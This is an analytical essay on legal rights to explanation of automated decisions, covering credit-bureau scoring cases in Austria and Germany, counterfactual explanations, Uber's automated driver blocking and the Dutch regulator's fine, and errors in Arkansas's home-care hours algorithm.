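An Austrian case shows how hard this can be to establish. In April 2019, a mail-order company asked a credit bureau for a customer's score. Such companies could automatically refuse to let customers with poor ratings pay by invoice or in instalments. The customer asked the bureau for information in April 2021, and both the data protection authority and a lower court held that the bureau had to explain its logic. In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned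 the lower court's judgment. The lower court had found that the bureau's scores were decisive for its clients in general, but it had not established that anyone had made a decision about this customer, and the possibility of one was not enough. Five years after the customer's request, no court had determined whether the company had refused the customer anything.

### Ten euros a month

The next European ruling concerned an Austrian mobile phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator turned the customer down after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit bureau. The customer won a ruling that the bureau had to explain its logic, but the enforcing authority decided that the bureau had already disclosed enough. In February 2022, the Vienna Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice what the bureau had to disclose. Austria's Federal Administrative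 Court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, paused another complaint until the Court of Justice answered.

Three years later, in February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled (case C-203/22) that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the bureau had actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

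The Court of Justice also ruled that a bureau that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the bureau's interests against the applicant's. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. The authority or court can therefore examine the weights even if the applicant never sees them, so the applicant relies on its judgement rather than the bureau's.

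### The judgments of October 2026

In Germany, SCHUFA had been able to rely on a 2014 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, that its scoring formula was a trade secret. Four people challenged the bureau's secrecy after receiving letters from it in 2023. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the letters listed the scores that SCHUFA had sent to its clients over the previous twelve months, the estimated chances of payment and a risk rating for each type of data, but the claimants wanted to know how the bureau had arrived at them.

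For the applicant in the American scorecard example, such a letter would rate credit history, utilisation and the missed payment as risks without showing how many points the applicant lost for each. SCHUFA's types of data include past defaults, the amount of credit in use, the length of a person's credit history and general details such as date of birth and gender. The parties disagreed about how much each type affected the scores.

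A regional appeal court in Dresden ruled largely for the claimants in October 2025. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of its judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back to Dresden. SCHUFA won, but the written reasons were less favourable to it, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). If a score really determined whether someone got a contract, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse by claiming in general terms that this would reveal a protected algorithm. Dresden now has to examine each score individually, and the claimants must redraft two requests that the Federal Court of Justice found too vague.

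The court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive, and named six regional appeal courts that had asked too much of consumers. According to *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), if SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows directly, courts will presume that the score caused the refusal. Applicants no longer need the bank's internal records at the outset. Such a presumption can still fail, for example if SCHUFA shows that the bank refused for another reason.

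The judgments are less helpful to people who want to know how SCHUFA rates them. The court doubted whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Hubrig objects that people now gain the right to look inside the model only after failing to get a loan or a flat, when it can do no more than limit the damage. Someone who has to apply and be refused before learning how the score works may also add an unhelpful entry to their file, because SCHUFA's data include credit activity in the past year, such as applications for credit cards.

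Article 15(1)(h) supports the court's reading because it ties the information about logic to automated decisions, and the Austrian judges read it in the same way. A broader right to inspect scores in advance needed a clearer basis in legislation, which Germany had already passed.

### A new score and new duties

SCHUFA launched a new score on 17 March 2026. By 20 April, more than 900,000 new users had registered with the bureau and its subsidiary bonify, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025* (2026). That is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that users understand the score. The new score uses twelve criteria, whereas Blasek counted more than 250 behind SCHUFA's six older scores for different industries. Fewer criteria should make the model easier to explain, although Hubrig doubts that the new score is as transparent as SCHUFA's advertising suggests. People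 also can't learn a particular bank's cut-off from a published list of criteria.

The new German legislation is section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. According to the consumer federation vzbv, an earlier version reached parliament in May 2024 but stalled when the governing coalition collapsed. Parliament passed the final version in April 2026 in the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), and it took effect on 20 November. Section 37a exempts scores that meet certain conditions from the ban on automated decisions. Anyone who produces such scores must disclose on request the personal data and criteria they used, how heavily the most influential criteria count, what the particular score means, and who received it. People can also contest a decision based on a score, give their point of view and have a person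 decide.

The disclosure duty applies even to people who have not been refused anything, so it appears to address much of Hubrig's complaint. It also covers more than the model, so someone whose file contains a stranger's debt could see that debt and find out which companies had received a score based on it.

Under the new rules, scorers may not use age, gender, names, addresses, social network data, or payments into and out of bank accounts. The legislature banned these factors instead of requiring scorers to explain their use. Scorers may count unpaid debts only under certain conditions, such as a court judgment or at least two written reminders about a debt that the person has not disputed.

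The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers the lender's role. The national rules implementing it apply from 20 November 2026, according to a summary by Austria's parliament. Under Article 18(8), consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Consumers can also give their view and request a review. Górski points out that the automated processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment, so nobody has to prove that a score was decisive. The EU's AI Act also contains a right to an explanation, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

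| Rule | Who has to explain | When | What they have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever made the automated decision, including a bureau whose score determined it | When an automated decision has affected the person | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Section 37a (Germany) | Whoever produced the score | On request | Data, criteria, main weights, the score's meaning and its recipients |
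| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | When its credit assessment involves automated processing | Logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision |

In Germany, the bureau and the lender now both have duties towards the same applicant. A lender can explain a bureau's score only if the bureau gives it enough information, so the lender will need to secure that information in its contract with the bureau. The directive does not define "logic". Górski lists possible readings, from a bare statement that the lender used AI to a complete set of formulas. A lender that reads the word narrowly could send a letter that explains little and claim to have complied.

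### Searching for the nearest approval

Counterfactual explanations are an attractive way to comply, because they are short and don't expose the formula. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, proposed them later in 2017 with Chris Russell. Their method looks for a profile x′ that is as similar as possible to the applicant's profile x but gets the desired result. It minimises

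λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The model is f, and y′ is the target score. The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and the second is the distance between the two profiles. λ controls how much the penalty matters. To calculate the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each factor by that factor's typical spread in the population, then adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

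The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between each person's value and the median value. Dividing by it puts years, percentages and missed payments on a common scale.

The applicant in the American example has three years of credit history, 70% utilisation and one missed payment. They score 506 and need 540. Suppose the typical spreads are four years, 20 percentage points and half a missed payment. If λ is 0.01, the best compromise is to reduce utilisation to 38.5%, which gives a score of 537.5, still too low for approval. If λ is 1, the score comes within 0.025 points of 540. The method raises λ until the score is close enough to the target, which here means reducing utilisation to 36%.

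Whether reducing utilisation to 36% counts as a smaller change than clearing the missed payment and reducing utilisation to 66% depends on how much utilisation varies in the group the firm uses for comparison:

| Change | Distance if utilisation has a spread of 20 points | Distance if it has a spread of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation falls to 36% | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Missed payment cleared, utilisation falls to 66% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
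| 17 more years of credit history | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The firm chooses the group and the measure of distance, so it also chooses which route to approval the applicant learns about. Neither measure accounts for the effort involved.

Suppose that the applicant's utilisation was 30%, but the bureau recorded 70% by mistake. The correct score is 600 + 6 − 30 − 30 = 546, so the lender should have approved the loan. A letter stating that 36% would have been enough may alert an applicant who knows their own figure to the error. If the letter instead says that they would have passed with no missed payment and a utilisation of 66% or less, they will conclude that the missed payment was the problem, because they know their utilisation is well below 66%. But clearing the missed payment would still leave their score below 540 while the wrong figure is on file.

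Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which the recorded debt-to-income ratio of a mortgage applicant called Aisha is wrong. The right counterfactual would reveal the mistake, but no procedure can ensure that she receives it, because clerical errors are more or less random. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank ask her to confirm the data on file. Section 37a lets Germans do this check themselves, at least for the data behind a score.

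### Evidence that should change a decision

The Court of Justice regards information about the logic as a means for people to use their rights under Article 22, including the right to contest a decision. If a counterfactual can be enough to satisfy Article 15, it ought to help someone mount a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues test this by ranking what a challenge can establish, from weakest to strongest:

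- The model's estimates are wrong for some profiles similar to the applicant's.
- The model makes a wrong decision about some similar profile.
- The decision about this applicant is wrong, given their true data and the risk that the lender accepts.
- The decision is wrong about what the lender cares about, because this applicant would have repaid.

Only the last two are reasons to reverse the decision. A counterfactual, they argue, reaches at most the second level, and only with the added intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. An applicant with 539 points could complain that someone with 540 got a loan. But any cut-off separates people who are almost identical, and some cut-offs are justified, as when a lender accepts an applicant aged 18 and refuses one aged 17. Even if the intuition is sound, the mistake may have been to approve the other person. Feature attributions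 from LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, reach only the lowest level.

Correcting a wrong entry works much better. If the applicant proves that their utilisation was 30%, the lender's own model gives a score of 546, and the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning the model it relies on. This argument assumes that the model is right about everyone with the corrected profile, but a lender that uses the model to refuse people cannot easily deny that.

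Equally good models can also disagree about a person. Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers they start from, and different choices can produce models with about the same overall accuracy that reach different decisions in individual cases. Suppose a bureau trains ten such models on the same data, and three approve the applicant while seven refuse. If approval is correct, seven models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, three are. Whichever is right, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting this applicant wrong. In general, the lower bound is

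θ = min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this disagreement to applicants. The report should also state how many models approved and how many refused, because θ alone doesn't show whether an applicant has good grounds for reversal. This figure is 30% both for someone whom seven of the ten models refuse and for someone whom only three refuse, although the second has a much better complaint. The bound also assumes that the data are accurate, but all ten models could agree on a refusal because they used the same wrong entry.

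The strongest level requires facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, and prove that, with ideal models, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. A lender rarely has a model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a member of staff that it matters. Even then, some mistakes can't be detected in time, such as rejecting a hopeless application from someone who would have won the lottery and repaid the loan.

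They argue that the GDPR already supports access to such evidence. The right to express a point of view can cover submitting new facts, and "meaningful information" can include the data on file, the disagreement between models and a chance to test other inputs. They present this as an interpretation, and it goes further than the Court of Justice did in 2025. Putting it into practice would also be expensive, since bureaus would have to train and check several models and lenders would have to read what applicants send. They reply that if a lender cannot support challenges properly, it may be wrong to automate the decision at all.

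### Letting applicants ask the questions

Huang and Grote would keep counterfactuals but let applicants choose them through a limited number of queries. They imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan patient, but would not predict it if he ate meat. The link between vegan diets and fatigue is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the link probably does not apply to him. He can use the counterfactual to argue that he is an exception if it concerns his diet and he knows enough medicine to see the problem.

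Huang and Grote argue that applicants should be able to rely on any counterfactual that exposes an improper factor, even if the firm can point to a smaller change that would also have led to approval. They add that people may not know which facts about themselves matter, just as a patient with a headache may not think to mention a change in routine. Like Vredenburgh, they therefore recommend caseworkers, which makes counterfactuals considerably more expensive to provide than people usually assume.

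The number of queries has to be limited because people could use them to copy the model or infer private information about others. The invented scorecard would be easy to copy. Its formula contains four unknown numbers, the starting value of 600 and the points for each of the three factors. An applicant who knows the formula's form and their own score could work out all four from three well-chosen queries that return scores. Complex models would take far more queries, and a system that answered only "approved" or "refused" would reveal less. But a bureau that wants to protect its formula has a reason to offer very few queries, while an applicant searching for an error needs many. The balancing procedure from the Dun & Bradstreet case could settle how many are reasonable.

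Repeat queries would help an applicant detect the misrecorded utilisation only if they thought to test it. If they entered their true figures and the model approved the application, they would know that something on file was wrong, but showing them the file would be quicker.

### Reasons that a person can use

Górski rejects the focus on technical explanations altogether. Górski argues that attributions and weights are useful mainly to the engineers who build and repair models, and that sending them to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction", in which a firm formally complies but the recipient learns nothing useful. In the studies Górski cites, including earlier work by Górski, people working in law did not know how to interpret the output of explanation tools. The studies did not test borrowers who had been refused credit, but there is little reason to expect them to find the same output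 easier to understand.

Górski proposes instead a justification, modelled on a court judgment, that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the decision. Judges must give reasons that others can examine, but they are not expected to describe their brain activity. A Polish judge who consults an expert cannot simply write that the expert has decided the matter. Similarly, a bank that buys a score from a bureau should not be able to answer an applicant just by citing the score. It has to explain why that score, together with everything else it knows, warrants a refusal.

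The comparison fits the loop between bank and bureau because it makes the company that decides responsible for the reasons. But a judge can question an expert, whereas a bank may receive little more than a number. Górski also underrates technical information by claiming that formulas and weights are of no use to consumers. A refused applicant could use the scorecard's formula and cut-off, and consumer groups can use the weights of more complicated models even if most applicants cannot.

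Górski is working on systems in which language models would write the justifications and fixed rules would guard against invented facts. Such a system could produce a clear refusal letter citing the bank's policy, the contract and the risk of lending to people who use 70% of their available credit. If the recipient actually uses 30%, the refusal would be wrong even if all of those reasons were sound.

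## Uber drivers: when human review is part of the explanation

When drivers asked Uber why it had closed their accounts, Uber replied that its staff had made the final decision. This mattered legally because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing. If employees really had decided, the drivers could not rely on that article, and the Dutch courts would not make Uber explain the logic of its software. The courts therefore had to find out what the employees had done, which they could not learn from even a perfect account of the software.

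### How a driver lost an account

Drivers get work through Uber's app, so they stop earning from it as soon as Uber blocks them. Uber blocked some drivers over suspected fraud and others over low passenger ratings.

To detect fraud, Uber used software that checked drivers' behaviour against dozens of rules, according to a law firm's summary, BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspicious behaviour: taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. An alert could lead to a temporary block. Uber said its risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account permanently. Under Uber's internal rules, they had to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

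The driver then received a message saying that Uber had closed the account for fraud and that the decision was final. Four drivers took Uber to court over such messages, and only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done.

Low ratings also led to automatic temporary blocks. According to the Dutch data protection regulator, the software permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low, although Uber denies this.

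Suppose a driver leaves the motorway to avoid an accident, and the software treats the longer route as a fraudulent detour. The trip data are accurate and the software applied its rule correctly. Someone can discover the mistake only by checking that day's traffic or asking the driver. The driver cannot explain the detour without being asked, because a message that mentions only "fraud" does not identify the trip.

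### The Amsterdam rulings

The four drivers initially lost most of their case. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court held that a unanimous decision by two employees counted as human intervention (WageIndicator case summary, *March 2021*). Uber had not told two of the drivers what they had done wrong, so the court ordered it to show them the personal data behind the decision. In a parallel case that month, the court ordered Ola, a rival platform, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

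The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases on 4 April 2023. The first concerned the four closed accounts. In the second, six drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated their ratings. In the third, three drivers asked Ola about its allocation of trips, its "fraud probability score" and the earnings profiles it kept on them.

In the first case, the court found no evidence that the work of Uber's risk team was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) by Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group that supported the drivers. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, or how they had influenced the decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted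 a blocked driver and based its decision on the conversation.

Three of the four drivers won. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview is better evidence of human intervention than an internal rule, because the driver has a chance to explain what happened, such as an accident on the motorway. But it doesn't show that the interviewer had the power to overrule the software or seriously considered doing so.

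The fourth driver also lost the claim to information about the software's logic, because the court held that Article 15 gives a right to this information only for fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in the case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and the person affected then has the same interest in understanding it. The court accepted that the Dutch text of Article 15 could include partly automated decisions, but relied on the English and French versions, which Metikoš thinks are just as ambiguous. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

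The narrow reading gives companies an incentive to add a human step. If an employee approves each account closure, the company does not have to explain the logic of its fraud software to the driver unless a court finds that the approval was a formality.

Where the drivers won, the companies had to disclose the factors they had considered and their respective weight "at an aggregate level". The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Uber had argued that disclosure would help fraudsters evade its checks and competitors copy them. The court replied that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets. Uber's worry about evasion is reasonable if drivers learn exactly how long a detour has to be before the software reports it, but telling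 an accused driver which trip looked suspicious reveals far less.

Uber's response to the judgment led to another case. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers and owed them €584,000, according to the drivers' union ADCU (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*). At €4,000 a day, that is 146 days of delay. The union says that Uber had sent the drivers only more information about the human review, and nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors behind the software's decision. So Uber had answered a demand for a model-level explanation by describing its staff's role, which the Court of Appeal had already found largely symbolic.

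### The fine of August 2026

The four drivers' case was about permanent closures, for which Uber could at least point to a risk team. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also examined the temporary blocks that came first. In August 2026, it announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000.

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator found that Uber had breached Article 22 by making fully automated decisions to block drivers, temporarily for suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently for persistently low ratings. It also found that Uber had breached Article 13, which requires companies to tell people about such decision-making when they collect their data. Uber did this between 2018 and 2022 and has since stopped.

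The investigation began when a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, so the drivers waited about six years for this decision. CNIL also says the Dutch authority based its finding on the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process.

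Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and excludes everyone blocked on suspicion of fraud, so it is a poor guide to the total. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

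A later review cannot make an automatic block a human decision, because the driver has already lost the income. Uber has a better argument if the blocks were short, because their effects may then have been too slight for Article 22. A driver may lose only one fare during a 20-minute block but be unable to pay the rent after a two-week one. The times of each block and reactivation would show how long the blocks lasted. Uber and the regulator contradict each other about who made the decisions to remove drivers permanently, and Uber's general policies can't resolve that. A court would need to see who opened each driver's file, what was on the screen, how long that person spent on the file and whether they could have kept the account open.

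### Keeping records that someone can review

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose that organisations design the whole decision-making process so that others can examine it later. They take the idea from English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision generally asks whether the official reached it properly, rather than whether it was right. Officials must consider all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones, and they may take advice but cannot hand the entire decision to someone else. A court can check most of this without understanding how a model works. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the same method of review would work for private companies, but not that companies should meet the same legal standards as public bodies.

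They divide the process into four stages and suggest records for each. The last column of the table applies their scheme to a driver's closed account.

| Stage | Steps | Records | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement | Aims and reasons, board minutes, risks found and measures taken, contracts with suppliers | Who chose to block drivers before any review, and why |
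| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Sources of data, choice of substitute measures, methods tried and dropped, test results | How often the software mistook honest detours for fraud |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff training and procedures, inputs and outputs, what staff saw and did, times, messages sent, later quality checks | Whether anyone studied the case, and how long the driver was without work |
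| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Reasons for each audit, findings and repairs, what the company released, to whom and when | Whether the company knew of a fault and corrected it |

Cobbe and colleagues insist that records from the decision-making stage must cover what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from written procedures. In the Amsterdam case, Uber relied on its written procedures, which required two employees to agree and to look beyond the software's findings. The court wanted evidence that the employees had done so.

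Suppose one employee opens a case, sees only the software's alert and confirms the fraud 17 seconds later. Another spends 12 minutes on a similar case, checks the route and the traffic, and phones the driver. If the company records only "confirmed by staff", nobody can tell these reviews apart. A useful log would include the times, the documents opened and whether the employee could reinstate the driver without a manager's approval. PPC Land reports that the Dutch regulator took a similar position in draft guidance in 2025, which says reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it.

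Even a detailed log needs interpretation. Seventeen seconds may be enough time to review a driver who accepted and abandoned 40 trips in an hour. If reviewers almost never overrule the software, they may be approving its decisions without reading the cases, or the software may almost always be right. The company could find out which by adding some old cases with known answers to the queue and counting how many of the false alarms among them reviewers catch.

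Cobbe and colleagues warn that a company that records everything can overwhelm its reviewers, and that detailed logs about people create privacy risks. They also accept that records achieve little unless an institution can act on them. They propose a framework but did not test it in a working company. Still, Uber's case supports their main point, since the missing evidence concerned what staff did with the software's output.

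### What people do with a recommendation

Even complete records might show that reviewers pay attention and still make poor decisions. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) collects experiments on how people use AI advice. Some found automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without enough scrutiny. In a 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues, people playing a game with financial risks followed AI advice even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment.

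The most relevant experiment for Uber's risk team is Dell'Acqua (2022), in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, because they spent less time on the candidates and clicked on fewer items. Experienced recruiters did better than others with the less accurate system but worse with the more accurate one. If a company improves its fraud software, its reviewers may therefore catch fewer of the remaining mistakes.

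Other people trust the software too little. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then showed them an AI system's answer and let them reconsider. The system was right 86% of the time, but when participants disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. They got 53.9% of answers right, compared with 55.5% for a group without AI, even though each correct answer earned them extra money.

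Telling reviewers how accurate the software is has little effect on how often they agree with it. Yin and colleagues (2019) told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with it 81% of the time and the second 75%. Feedback on the model's real performance had more effect. Even so, participants still agreed with the model in about 75% of cases after learning that it had been right only 55% of the time.

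Most of these participants were not deciding about anyone's livelihood, and none worked at Uber, so the percentages may not apply there. The experiments still undermine the assumption that adding a person to an accurate system will make it more accurate. Buijsman argues that decision-makers need explanations to know when to rely on a system, but concedes that current explanations usually don't make this possible.

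Buijsman proposes changing what the software does so that people can explain the final decision without referring to an opaque model, rather than merely check its outputs. At Uber, the software could pick out trips for investigation without labelling them as fraud. An employee would then examine the route, hear from the driver and write down reasons based on that evidence. If the alert were the only reason the employee could give, Uber would not close the account.

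### The case against review

The same experiments can support the opposite conclusion, that a system that is accurate enough should decide alone. Buijsman cites London (2019), who puts accuracy before explanation in medicine. Krishnan (2020) adds that auditors can detect discrimination from the pattern of a system's results without an explanation of the model. On this view, human review is worth having only if it improves the results, and in the hotel experiment people would have done far better by always accepting the machine's answer.

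But whether review improves the results depends on which mistakes matter most. Suppose the software reports 1,000 drivers, of whom 900 committed fraud and 100 did not, and Uber can either close all the accounts or have someone review them:

| | Innocent drivers cleared | Guilty drivers cleared | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Careful reviewer | 60 | 45 | 91.5% |
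| Careless reviewer | 60 | 120 | 84% |

The careless reviewer makes the process less accurate but still saves 60 innocent drivers from losing their accounts. Clearing them costs 120 missed frauds, so the review is worthwhile if

60 × harm of a wrongful closure > 120 × harm of a missed fraud

In other words, a wrongful closure has to be more than twice as harmful as a missed fraud. It may well be, because the Court of Appeal noted that the accusations could affect drivers' taxi licences, and Uber had warned one driver that it might notify the police. But a driver who gets away with fraud can overcharge passengers for months. Someone at the company has to decide how to weigh these harms, and the institutional explanation should include the reasons for that decision.

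Review also takes time. A team that receives 600 alerts a day needs 100 hours to spend ten minutes on each, but only three hours and 20 minutes to spend 20 seconds on each, so a company under pressure to cut costs has a strong incentive to let its reviews become symbolic. While a case waits, an innocent driver may stay blocked or a dishonest one may keep working. A company could reduce the harm to innocent drivers by keeping the account open and withholding only the fare for the disputed trip, at least when passengers are in no danger.

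Reviewing cases only when drivers ask would be even cheaper, but it would miss drivers who don't know they can ask. In a survey the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents didn't know about their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land.

European law may come to require less human review. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could let software alone make a decision even if a person could have made it. A platform that met the conditions would no longer need to claim that its staff had decided, and a blocked driver would have to challenge the software's decision directly.

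## Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho: errors found through litigation

Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care many disabled people received each week. After that, nurses still visited and asked questions, but software set the hours. Arkansas had deliberately taken the decision away from its staff, whereas Uber had defended its decisions by pointing to staff involvement. The care came through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which the states run and the federal government helps to fund. Idaho had made a similar change in 2011 to how it set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. People in both states sued, and most of what is known about the faults in the two systems comes from their lawsuits.

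### From answers to hours

The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal government approved its care programme, ARChoices, on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. The state chose a method called Resource Utilization Groups, from interRAI, a nonprofit network of health researchers.

A nurse answers more than 280 questions about the person and scores everyday tasks, generally from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). About 60 of the answers count towards the hours. The software uses them in a kind of flowchart to put the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours, according to *ARChoices*, a handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented recipients. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one item meant losing dozens of hours a month.

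The method determines only how much care each group needs relative to the others. The state decides how many hours that amounts to. In simplified form,

weekly hours for group g = w_g × h

where w_g is the group's weight and h is the number of hours the state allows for a weight of 1. A group with a weight of 3 gets 45 hours if h is 15 and 30 hours if h is 10. Research can support the weights, but h depends on how much the state is willing to spend. Legal Aid of Arkansas reports that the department admitted in court documents to having lost the data on which it based the hours.

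*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes the case of Bradley Ledgerwood, a small-town politician with cerebral palsy. His home-care hours fell from 56 a week to 32, a cut of 43%, although his condition had not changed. Ledgerwood and six others later sued in state court, alleging that their hours had been cut by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They described harms including going without food, remaining in soiled clothing and missing treatments, according to Midpage's summary (2017).

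The plaintiffs were among the people who had lost the most hours. In May 2016, the department found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said that the old system had been open to favouritism and that many people gained from the new one. But the department produced no figures on the size of the cuts or increases, so nobody could tell whether the state had moved hours to the people who needed them most or had mainly cut care.

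### A mistake discovered in court

Ledgerwood had first sued in federal court in 2016, together with Ethel Jacobs, who was 90. The judge dismissed his claim for lack of standing, but hers went to trial. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, asked Brant Fries, the researcher behind the method, to work out her group from her assessment. His result differed from the state's. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software was using the wrong calculation and said the state would restore her hours.

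The state's software supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later estimated that this reduced hours for about 19% of recipients. He did not regard it as an error, because New York used the same version, but he told the state that the other version was a slightly better match for Arkansas. Separately, the supplier accepted blame for coding cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few.

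Reading the whole intended method would not have revealed either problem, because the software did not follow it. Department staff were not in a position to notice the problems either. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the head of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could.

Jacobs won only part of the case. In November 2016, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas dismissed the claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules definite enough for people to know how the state decides, but upheld the claim that the state's notices were inadequate (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2016). The state then rewrote its notices, added lists of the answers that had changed since the previous assessment, and resumed using the algorithm. Recipients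 could now see, for example, that a nurse had given them a lower score for eating, and could dispute it. But because the lists showed only changed answers, they would not have alerted recipients to software that mishandled a diagnosis they had always had.

### Why the state court stopped the algorithm

The state case was about a different notice, which Arkansas law requires an agency to publish before it adopts a rule. The department had announced that it was merging two care programmes without mentioning the new way of setting hours. In February 2017, a county court barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs and reducing their hours under the new method. The state's supreme court upheld that order in November. In May 2018, the county court barred the department from using the method for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

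The court stopped the algorithm because the state had not announced it properly, not because of the errors involving diabetes and cerebral palsy. Its ruling did not depend on whether the software worked correctly. A proper announcement might still have prevented some of the harm, because recipients could have asked about the size of the cuts before they happened. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that De Liban found the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. In University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Fries recommends keeping existing recipients on their old hours or at least changing their care gradually.

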